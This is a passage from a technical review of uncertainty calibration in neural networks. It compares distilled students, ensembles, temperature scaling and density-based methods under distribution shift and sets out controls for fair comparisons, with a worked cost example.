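These figures compare the students with other single-pass methods, but not with their teachers or an ordinary network, so they can't show what distillation preserved. One of the four OOD sets consists of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which still have correct labels. The bootstrap student separated them from clean images with an AUROC of 0.98. This would be a flaw if the student classified most of them correctly, because it would then be assigning high uncertainty to correct answers.

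#### Language models

Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, distilled two kinds of teacher built on Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. One teacher averages the model's answers to several differently worded prompts. The other puts a Laplace approximation over a small set of fine-tuned weights and averages over samples from it. The students used the same underlying model and learned either the average (softmax students) or the spread (Dirichlet students). The table shows the ECE on four in-distribution text-classification tasks:

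| Task | Prompt teacher | Softmax student | Dirichlet student | Laplace teacher | Softmax student | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| SST2 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| YouTube comments | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.097 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| Yahoo questions | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

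Students had a lower ECE than their teacher in seven of eight cases with the prompt teacher and in four of eight with the Laplace teacher. They also ran much faster, with the Dirichlet student 11 to 36 times as fast as the prompt teacher. Nemani and colleagues point out that a perfect copy can't beat its teacher, and they attribute the improvement to side effects such as early stopping. They stopped training when the student's log loss on the true labels no longer improved, so the labels influenced which student they kept. They compared the students only with their teachers, not with the same model fine-tuned directly on the labels, so the results don't show whether an engineer needs the teacher at all.

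Nemani and colleagues also trained models on Amazon reviews and tested whether total uncertainty distinguished those reviews from the other three datasets. The Dirichlet student of the prompt teacher had a higher AUROC than its teacher on all three: 0.82 against 0.40 for SST2, 0.96 against 0.86 for YouTube and 1.00 against 0.90 for Yahoo.

The Yahoo figure may be an artefact. The student's average entropy on Yahoo was 2.16, but a two-class model's entropy can't exceed 0.69 nats (1 bit), so the model must have had a different output layer for Yahoo's ten classes. If that layer was untrained, we would expect near-uniform predictions.

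Another reason the SST2 result is ambiguous is that SST2, like the Amazon reviews, is a sentiment task, so a model trained on one may do well on the other. The teacher's low uncertainty on SST2 could then be correct, and the student's extra uncertainty would make it underconfident. Accuracy under this shift would resolve the ambiguity, but the paper reports only uncertainty.

### Tests on unfamiliar inputs with correct labels

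Li and Hoiem did test students on unfamiliar inputs that have correct labels. Besides the cats and dogs of unseen breeds described earlier, they built three other tasks:

- For recognising gender from faces, the familiar faces belong to people aged 18 to 59, and the unfamiliar ones to people outside that range.
- For sorting animals into mammals, birds, fish, and reptiles and amphibians, half the ImageNet classes in each group are familiar and the other half unfamiliar.
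- For recognising 20 kinds of object, the familiar and unfamiliar photographs come from two similar collections that different people assembled at different times.

They trained ensembles of ten networks and distilled the average prediction, with the true labels as a second target. Ordinary distillation used only the familiar training images. A variant called G-distillation added about a quarter as many unlabelled images from a related collection, with the ensemble's predictions as targets. For the cat-and-dog task, the extra images came from ImageNet. None of the extra images appeared in the test sets.

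The table gives log loss on the unfamiliar images, with ECE in brackets. Li and Hoiem limited all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 before computing log loss, so that a few extreme mistakes wouldn't dominate it.

| Task | Single network | Single network, temperature-scaled | Ensemble of temperature-scaled networks | Distilled student | G-distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.542 (0.109) | 0.400 (0.087) | 0.363 (0.077) | 0.364 (0.086) | 0.337 (0.075) |
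| Cat or dog | 0.423 (0.078) | 0.295 (0.060) | 0.229 (0.042) | 0.332 (0.058) | 0.307 (0.054) |
| Animals | 1.128 (0.187) | 0.866 (0.118) | 0.772 (0.080) | 0.863 (0.104) | 0.830 (0.096) |
| Objects | 0.128 (0.010) | 0.128 (0.010) | 0.123 (0.010) | 0.122 (0.009) | 0.122 (0.010) |

The students did clearly better than an ordinary network on the first three tasks, but they usually did worse than the ensemble. The G-distilled student had a lower log loss than the ensemble on the gender task, but on cats and dogs it kept only about 60% of the ensemble's improvement over a single network. Li and Hoiem rank the ensemble of temperature-scaled networks first overall.

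The case for distillation is weakest against temperature scaling, which needs only one network and one number fitted on familiar images. On unfamiliar cats and dogs, the temperature-scaled network had a lower log loss than either distilled student. On the animal task, ordinary distillation practically matched it. Li and Hoiem conclude that neither kind of distillation consistently outperforms temperature scaling. On familiar cats and dogs, the students also had higher error rates (1.8% and 2.1%) than the single network (1.6%).

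Averaging temperature-scaled networks also made calibration slightly worse on familiar animals, raising the ECE from 0.012 to 0.024. This is probably because the networks were already calibrated, and averaging lowers confidence while raising accuracy.

The results differ slightly for confident errors. Li and Hoiem measured the error rate among predictions with at least 99% confidence, which should be below 1%. For unfamiliar faces, it was 6.0% for the single network, 1.0% for the ensemble and 0.1% for the G-distilled student. For unfamiliar cats and dogs, it was 5.3%, 1.3% and 2.2%. For avoiding confident errors, a student may therefore be as good as the ensemble on one task and clearly worse on another.

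Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, reached a more favourable conclusion for text classifiers. They applied temperature scaling to each network, averaged the networks, and distilled the average. They set the teacher's temperature to minimise its calibration error and left the student's at 1, so that the student would learn calibrated probabilities directly. They tested on labelled examples from similar tasks in other datasets. For instance, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had to judge whether a passage answers a question. Students of better-calibrated teachers tended to be better calibrated, and the approach was competitive with methods that need more computation to run.

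### What the transfer set has to contain

An ensemble's training data are poorly suited to teaching a student network the ensemble's uncertainty, because every member has already learned those labels and the members tend to agree. Even if the ensemble averages only 40% confidence on images of house numbers, a student trained only on the ensemble's training photographs is never trained to match that figure.

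Malinin and colleagues showed this on a two-dimensional dataset of three spirals. A student distilled from an ensemble of 100 networks reproduced the ensemble's uncertainty near the data, but far from the data its knowledge uncertainty was low in some patches. They then added a ring of distant points to the transfer set, with the ensemble's predictions as targets. The student's uncertainty became much more like the ensemble's, and its error rate barely changed (12.50% against 12.47%).

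For images, they added CIFAR-100 photographs to the transfer set of the CIFAR-10 student, and CIFAR-10 photographs to those of the other two. They then tested detection on LSUN scenes, which no model had trained on. The table gives the AUROC in percent, using total uncertainty:

| Training set | Single network | Ensemble | Student of the average | With extra images | Student of the spread | With extra images |
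|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 83.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 69.7 | 68.7 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Without extra training images, the student trained on the ensemble's average prediction was worse than a single network at detecting out-of-distribution inputs on two of the three training sets. With extra images, the CIFAR students trained on the spread of the ensemble's predictions matched or slightly exceeded the ensemble, but the extra images did not help on TinyImageNet.

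In Malinin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, these students were also more uncertain than the ensemble on OOD images. If the target is the class prior, this extra uncertainty could give them a lower OCE than the teacher. But it comes from a poorly fitting Dirichlet, and the paper doesn't report calibration error on OOD inputs.

Engineers who add unlabelled images this way don't have to decide which ones are unfamiliar, because the ensemble supplies a separate target for each. Malinin and colleagues compared this with a network trained on CIFAR-100 labels and a completely flat target for every added CIFAR-10 image. Its ECE on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images was 37.9%, and they suggest that the flat targets had made it very underconfident. The student of the average, trained on the same added images with the ensemble's targets, had an ECE of 1.9%, down from 8.2% without the added images.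 That drop didn't recur on the other two datasets.

The extra inputs still have to cover the unfamiliar inputs the student will be given. In a two-dimensional experiment, Li and Hoiem's G-distilled student performed about as well as the ensemble on unfamiliar points when the unlabelled points covered the same region. Li and Hoiem suspect it fell short on photographs because no collection can densely cover all unfamiliar photographs. *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation* (2019) likewise describes its student's uncertainty as decent in-distribution, with room for improvement on OOD inputs.

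### A Gaussian process as the teacher

Adding unfamiliar inputs to the transfer set helps only if the teacher is uncertain about them. Wong and Chen (2024), in *Distilling Distributional Uncertainty from a Gaussian Process*, show that an ensemble can be confident about such inputs. They trained models on two clusters of 50 points each in a plane. A single ReLU network was almost certain everywhere except near the boundary between the classes. An ensemble of 20 was less certain close to the boundary but still very confident far from the data. A student distilled from that ensemble would learn the same confidence, no matter how many distant points the transfer set included.

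Wong and Chen therefore used a Gaussian process, whose confidence falls with distance from the training points. In *Distilling knowledge from Gaussian process teacher to neural network student* (2023), Wong, Zhang and Chen had already trained a network to copy a Gaussian process on in-distribution inputs. In the new paper, Wong and Chen used the Gaussian process to assign probabilities to 2,000 points spread evenly over a square much larger than the region with data, then trained a small network on those probabilities. The student's confidence fell with distance from the two clusters, much as the teacher's did.

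Unlike the teacher, the student can't remain uncertain at every distance beyond the square. It is itself a ReLU network, so its confidence must eventually rise back towards 100% as inputs move farther away in almost any direction.

The task in the second experiment was to detect stutters in three-second clips of speech. The training clips came from only four speakers and the test clips from others, so this is a case of labelled shift. The teacher, a Gaussian process, wasn't clearly better than an ordinary network. It scored 0.03 and the network 0.05 on a normalised log loss where higher is better, and their predictions had the same average entropy.

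Wong and Chen then made the shift more severe by training only on the two female speakers, and measured error rates among each model's most confident predictions. The ordinary network's error rate rose at the highest confidence levels. The rise was smaller for the Gaussian process and its student, which supports both comparisons.

However, that student was trained to match the Gaussian process only on the female speakers' training clips. A second student was also trained on the teacher's outputs for the two male speakers and for a separate set of clips from other speakers, but it did no better. So adding unfamiliar inputs to the transfer set, which clearly helped in the two-dimensional example, didn't help with real recordings. The error curves also depend only on how each model ranks its predictions, so they don't measure whether the student's probabilities were better calibrated.

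## Baselines and controls for a fair comparison

Several of the experiments so far lack a comparison that would show what the surrogate contributed. An engineer running a new comparison or auditing a published one needs strong baselines applied to the source network itself. They also need controls, because lower accuracy, extra data or low confidence on every input can look like better calibration.

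### Rivals that adjust the network itself

Temperature scaling is the cheapest rival, and it changes none of the network's answers. A deep ensemble multiplies the cost by the number of networks. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared both with a single network on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, made with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The upper quartile in this table is the ECE that a method exceeded on the worst quarter of those versions:

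| Test set | Method | ECE: median | ECE: upper quartile | Brier score: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet | Single network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

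Five members gave most of the ensemble's benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the ordinary one under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensemble's extra size doesn't explain its advantage. Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration. It raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 on a dataset of advertising clicks with randomly reassigned categories.

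Outlier exposure changes the training instead. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(f(x), \mathcal{U})\bigr]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is log loss, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution over classes, and the second average runs over an auxiliary collection of outliers. That collection has to be separate from the OOD test data.

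ACET needs no such collection because it generates noise images. For each one, it searches nearby images for the version that makes the network most confident, then trains the network to be unsure about that version. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* reports very uneven results. For a CIFAR-10 network, ACET lowered average confidence from 82.5% to 10.0% on noise and from 80.0% to 26.3% on house numbers. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data, average confidence stayed at 76.4%. The ReLU theorem still applies after this training. Multiplying noise images by a median factor of 45.3 raised the CIFAR-10 network's confidence to 99.9%, compared with a median factor of 8.1 before ACET training.

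Another option is to add a "none of these" class and train it on outliers. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison on photographs of plant diseases, treats this as a kind of upper bound on what is possible when the engineer already has labelled OOD examples, which is a demanding assumption.

Even with such a class, a network can be certain about an ordinary class far from the data, because any class's logit may grow fastest there. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, prevent this by making the extra logit depend on squared features:

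$$z_{\text{none}}(x) = \sum_j u_j\, g_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad u_j > 0$$

Here $g_j(x)$ are the features that enter the last layer. The ordinary logits are linear in these features, so the extra logit eventually overtakes them, but this may happen only at large feature values. Suppose there is a single feature $g$, the logit for "cat" is $2g$, and the extra logit is $0.05g^2 - 5$. At $g = 10$ the logits are 20 and 0, so the network still assigns "cat" a probability of almost 1. The extra logit is the larger one only above $g \approx 42$.

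Networks that predict numbers need a different target. In *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) generate unfamiliar inputs by moving training points step by step to where the data are sparser. They then train the network's variance towards a chosen prior at those points. They fit the mean prediction first, so the extra training doesn't damage it. The method depends on an estimate of the data's density, and a poor estimate can put the generated inputs in the wrong places.

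### Rescaling confidence by feature density

The closest rivals to a kernel density surrogate also measure distance in the network's features, but use it to adjust the network's own confidence. In density-aware calibration (DAC), from Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, every input gets its own temperature:

$$q(x) = \text{softmax}\bigl(z(x)/S(x)\bigr), \qquad S(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l\, s_l(x)$$

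where $s_l(x)$ is the distance in layer $l$ from the input to its $k$-th nearest training image (the 50th for CIFAR-10). The weights $w_l$ can't be negative, so distance never raises confidence. Tomani and colleagues fit them on ordinary held-out images.

Suppose DAC uses one layer, with $w_0 = 0.8$ and a weight of 2. It would lower the network's confidence from 97% to 93% for a picture at distance 0.2, and to 46% for one at distance 1. Normalising the feature vectors limits the distances and therefore the temperature, but a ReLU network's logits can grow too large for that temperature to offset.

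The gains over temperature scaling varied widely. On average over clean images and five strengths of corruption, DAC lowered the ECE of one CIFAR-100 network from 0.115 to 0.065. A vision transformer had an ECE of 0.038 without recalibration, 0.042 with temperature scaling, and 0.038 with both temperature scaling and DAC, so recalibration gave no net improvement. On unlabelled OOD images, the paper reports only detection results, with AUROC rising from 0.849 to 0.855 for one network.

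In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested DAC on natural shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. DAC helped substantially on mammograms, made little difference on several datasets, and made some methods worse on tissue slides. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) extends the idea to 3D object detection, with density-aware versions of temperature scaling, sigmoid regression and isotonic regression.

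Feature density works less well as a replacement for the network's confidence. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) tested how well uncertainty measures separated correct from incorrect answers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.782, while DDU, which uses only the density of the features, had 0.673. On simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, DDU scored 0.467, worse than chance. SNGP, which puts a Gaussian process on the features and takes its uncertainty from the resulting class predictions, reached 0.833 on CIFAR-10. Monte Carlo dropout (0.866) and an ensemble (0.850) scored higher.

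Postels and colleagues call this property calibration, but it concerns only the order of the scores. The result is still a reason for caution when building a surrogate, since an unusual picture may be easy to classify and an ordinary one may be ambiguous.

### The same data for every method

A method that uses OOD images during fitting has an advantage that may be unrelated to its design. Roschewitz and colleagues examined this across eight classification tasks and 420 trained models. One method, energy-based calibration, had achieved the best published results on corrupted images, but it used photographs of textures as well as ordinary held-out images. They gave the same textures to temperature scaling, which then did at least as well. Once they controlled for the textures, they found no significant differences between the recalibration methods.

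The OOD images were textures unrelated to any of the tasks, and a set about a tenth the size of the ordinary held-out set was usually enough. Using them improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on ordinary images, and with ensembles it often worsened calibration on both. For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend fitting an ordinary temperature to each member before averaging. A fair comparison therefore makes the OOD data available but optional for every method, and reports results with and without them.

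Comparisons should also control for pretraining, because in the same study, classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, regardless of recalibration method. If a surrogate uses features from a pretrained network, the models it is compared with should start from that network too.

An auditor should also check each competing method's results against those in its original paper. In Dey and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-100 network trained with ACET had an average confidence of about 59% on images of house numbers, compared with 21% for the source network. In the original ACET paper, ACET lowered that average from 57% to 23%. The underlying networks differ, so both results may be right, but a gap this large should be explained.

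### A constant forecast

A constant forecast of the class prior can score perfectly on both ECE and OCE, so those measures alone can't show a surrogate's value. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models that grade other models' answers, uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures and treats ECE as secondary.

A constant prediction can be hard to beat under heavy shift. With ten equally common classes, giving each a probability of 10% yields a log loss of 2.30. In Ovadia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the single uncorrected network did worse than that on the worst quarter of the corrupted versions, with a log loss of about 2.36 or higher. The corresponding figures were 1.69 for temperature scaling and 1.54 for the ensemble. Beating only the uncorrected network on such images is therefore weak evidence in a surrogate's favor.

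### The network's probabilities with the surrogate's distance signal

A kernel density surrogate mixes a vote among training points with the class prior, and its weight on the vote falls with distance. To find out which part earns the gain, the engineer can keep that weight, $w(x)$, and replace the vote with the network's own probabilities. This gives four models to compare:

| | Without the distance weight | With the distance weight |
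|---|---|---|
| Network's probabilities | Source network | Density-mixing control |
| Surrogate's vote | Vote alone | Full surrogate |

Suppose the weight for a house number is 0.05. The network's 97% confidence becomes 0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.10, or about 14%, and a vote of 90% also becomes 14%. The weight then accounts for all of the lower confidence, and the engineer can drop the vote. But if the full surrogate has a better log loss than the control on blurred animals, the vote is improving the predictions for those images.

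*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* gives another reason to run this control. Its guarantee of near-uniform confidence far from the data holds for any classifier mixed in this way, if every Gaussian in the background density is wider than every Gaussian in the in-distribution density. A similar guarantee for a surrogate is therefore no evidence that the surrogate's own class probabilities are good.

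The weight $w(x)$ can come from a density, a classifier or a Gaussian process. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a binary classifier separating ordinary inputs from outliers is a powerful detector when trained jointly with the main network. Its probability that an input is ordinary could serve as the weight. With a Gaussian process, the engineer could use the fraction of prior variance removed by the training data. A distilled student provides no such weight, so its control is the same small network trained directly on the labels.

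### Keeping the answers fixed

A surrogate can improve its ECE by becoming less accurate. Suppose the network is right on 70% of blurred photographs with 85% confidence, and the surrogate is right on 40% with 40% confidence. The surrogate's ECE is 0 and the network's is 0.15, but few engineers would choose the surrogate because it is wrong twice as often.

A fair comparison takes every answer from the network and scores both models on the probability they assign to that answer. If the network answers "cat" and the surrogate gives "dog" 60% and "cat" 30%, the surrogate's confidence in the network's answer is 30%. Both models are then predicting whether the network is right, so any difference in their scores must come from their confidence. An engineer who plans to use the surrogate's own answers should also report its accuracy and full log loss.

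### Choosing the test inputs

A fair comparison needs more than one strength of blur, because the ranking of methods can change as the shift grows. Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration improved the calibration of newer image models on clean and mildly corrupted photographs. But at the two highest of five severities, temperature scaling raised the ECE of one of these models, EVA, by 0.018 and 0.034. These models start out underconfident, so recalibration raises their confidence, which hurts calibration once accuracy drops. A test at mild severity alone would have favoured temperature scaling and missed this reversal.

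Artificial corruptions make it easy to control the severity of a shift, but the comparison should also include other labelled shifts. Photographs from another camera, hospital or country are closer to the inputs a system receives in use.

The unlabelled inputs should include both near ones, such as animals missing from the class list, and far ones, such as house numbers and noise. The ACET results show that a method can nearly eliminate confidence on far inputs while leaving it unchanged on near ones, so pooling the two would hide the difference.

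None of these inputs should influence any setting, including the kernel width, the constant that makes a density surrogate cautious, and the choice of layer. The same applies to close relatives of the test inputs, because an engineer who tunes on Gaussian blur has learned something about motion blur. A sound order of work is:

1. Train the source network and build the surrogate and its rivals from the same training data.
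2. Fit every temperature, weight and constant on the held-out ordinary images and, where a method uses them, the shared OOD images.
3. Remove from the auxiliary images anything that also appears in a test set.
4. Fix all settings, choose the main measure, and only then run the tests.

### How many examples

If a model is right on 70% of $n$ independent examples, the standard error of that figure is

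$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

If a model's measured accuracy is 70% on 500 examples, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be from 66% to 74%. A three-point gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. Reducing the standard error to one point requires 2,100 examples.

Binned ECE is noisy. If 500 predictions, all close to 70% confidence, are split into 15 equally sized bins, each bin holds about 33. Even a perfectly calibrated model would then show an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, which is larger than many of the improvements papers report.

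Testing two models on the same photographs and analyzing the difference in score on each one makes the comparison much more precise, because hard photographs tend to be hard for both models. Suppose a surrogate's Brier score is better by 0.02 on average over 500 photographs. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, treating the two sets as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.022 for the difference, slightly more than the gain. But if the differences on each photograph have a standard deviation of 0.2, the paired standard error is 0.009, less than half the gain.

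The 40,000 images made by corrupting 500 photographs in 80 ways are not independent, so to estimate the error, the engineer should resample the original photographs and keep all the corrupted versions of each one together. Results also vary between training runs, and Postels and colleagues averaged theirs over five. For unlabelled inputs, the number of different datasets usually matters more than the number of images in each, because ten thousand images of house numbers give a precise average confidence for house numbers but not for other subjects, such as foxes.

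### Reading a results table

This invented example has ten equally common animal classes. All four columns give the average confidence in the source network's answers. For simplicity, every picture within a row gets the same confidence. The recalibrated network uses a single temperature fitted on clean photographs.

| Test images | Network's accuracy | Network | Recalibrated network | Surrogate | Constant |
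|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean animals | 95% | 98% | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Mildly blurred animals | 90% | 96% | 91% | 70% | 10% |
| Heavily blurred animals | 50% | 85% | 75% | 30% | 10% |
| Foxes (not among the classes) | – | 92% | 85% | 82% | 10% |
| House numbers | – | 90% | 82% | 12% | 10% |

Suppose also that a wrong answer costs €5 and a human check costs €1. The system should answer by itself when the chance of a mistake is below 20%, so it answers at 80% confidence or more and otherwise abstains. The average cost per image is then:

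| Test images | Network | Recalibrated network | Surrogate | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean animals | €0.25 | €0.25 | €0.25 | €1 |
| Mildly blurred animals | €0.50 | €0.50 | €1 | €1 |
| Heavily blurred animals | €2.50 | €1 | €1 | €1 |
| Foxes | €5 | €5 | €5 | €1 |
| House numbers | €5 | €5 | €1 | €1 |

On clean animals, the recalibrated network and the surrogate are both perfectly calibrated. The constant baseline's 10% confidence is 85 points below the network's accuracy.

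The surrogate does worse than the recalibrated network on mildly blurred photographs. It is underconfident by 20 points, so it sends every photograph to a person, although the network would have been right on nine out of ten. These unnecessary referrals double the cost. With 500 photographs, the standard error of the accuracy is 1.3 points, so chance could explain the recalibrated network's one-point gap but not the surrogate's 20-point gap.

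Heavy blur reverses the order. The surrogate's confidence is 20 points too low, the recalibrated network's is 25 points too high and the original network's is 35 points too high. The surrogate's error is 5 points smaller than the recalibrated network's, but this saves no money because both abstain.

Testing on house numbers alone would have missed the surrogate's failure on foxes. Its features place a fox close to the dogs, its confidence stays above 80%, and the system gives a wrong answer every time. On house numbers, the surrogate works as intended and saves €4 per image. Averaged over the two unlabelled sets, OCE is 0.74 for the recalibrated network, 0.37 for the surrogate and 0 for the constant. A paper that reported only this average could claim that the surrogate halves the error, even though the constant has a lower error than both.

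The total cost depends on the mix of images. Suppose that out of every 1,000 images, 800 are clean, 150 mildly blurred, 30 heavily blurred, 10 foxes and 10 house numbers. The network then costs €450, the recalibrated network €405, the surrogate €440 and the constant €1,000. Compared with the recalibrated network, the surrogate saves €40 on house numbers but costs €75 more on mildly blurred images. It would be cheaper only if there were more than one house number for every eight mildly blurred images.
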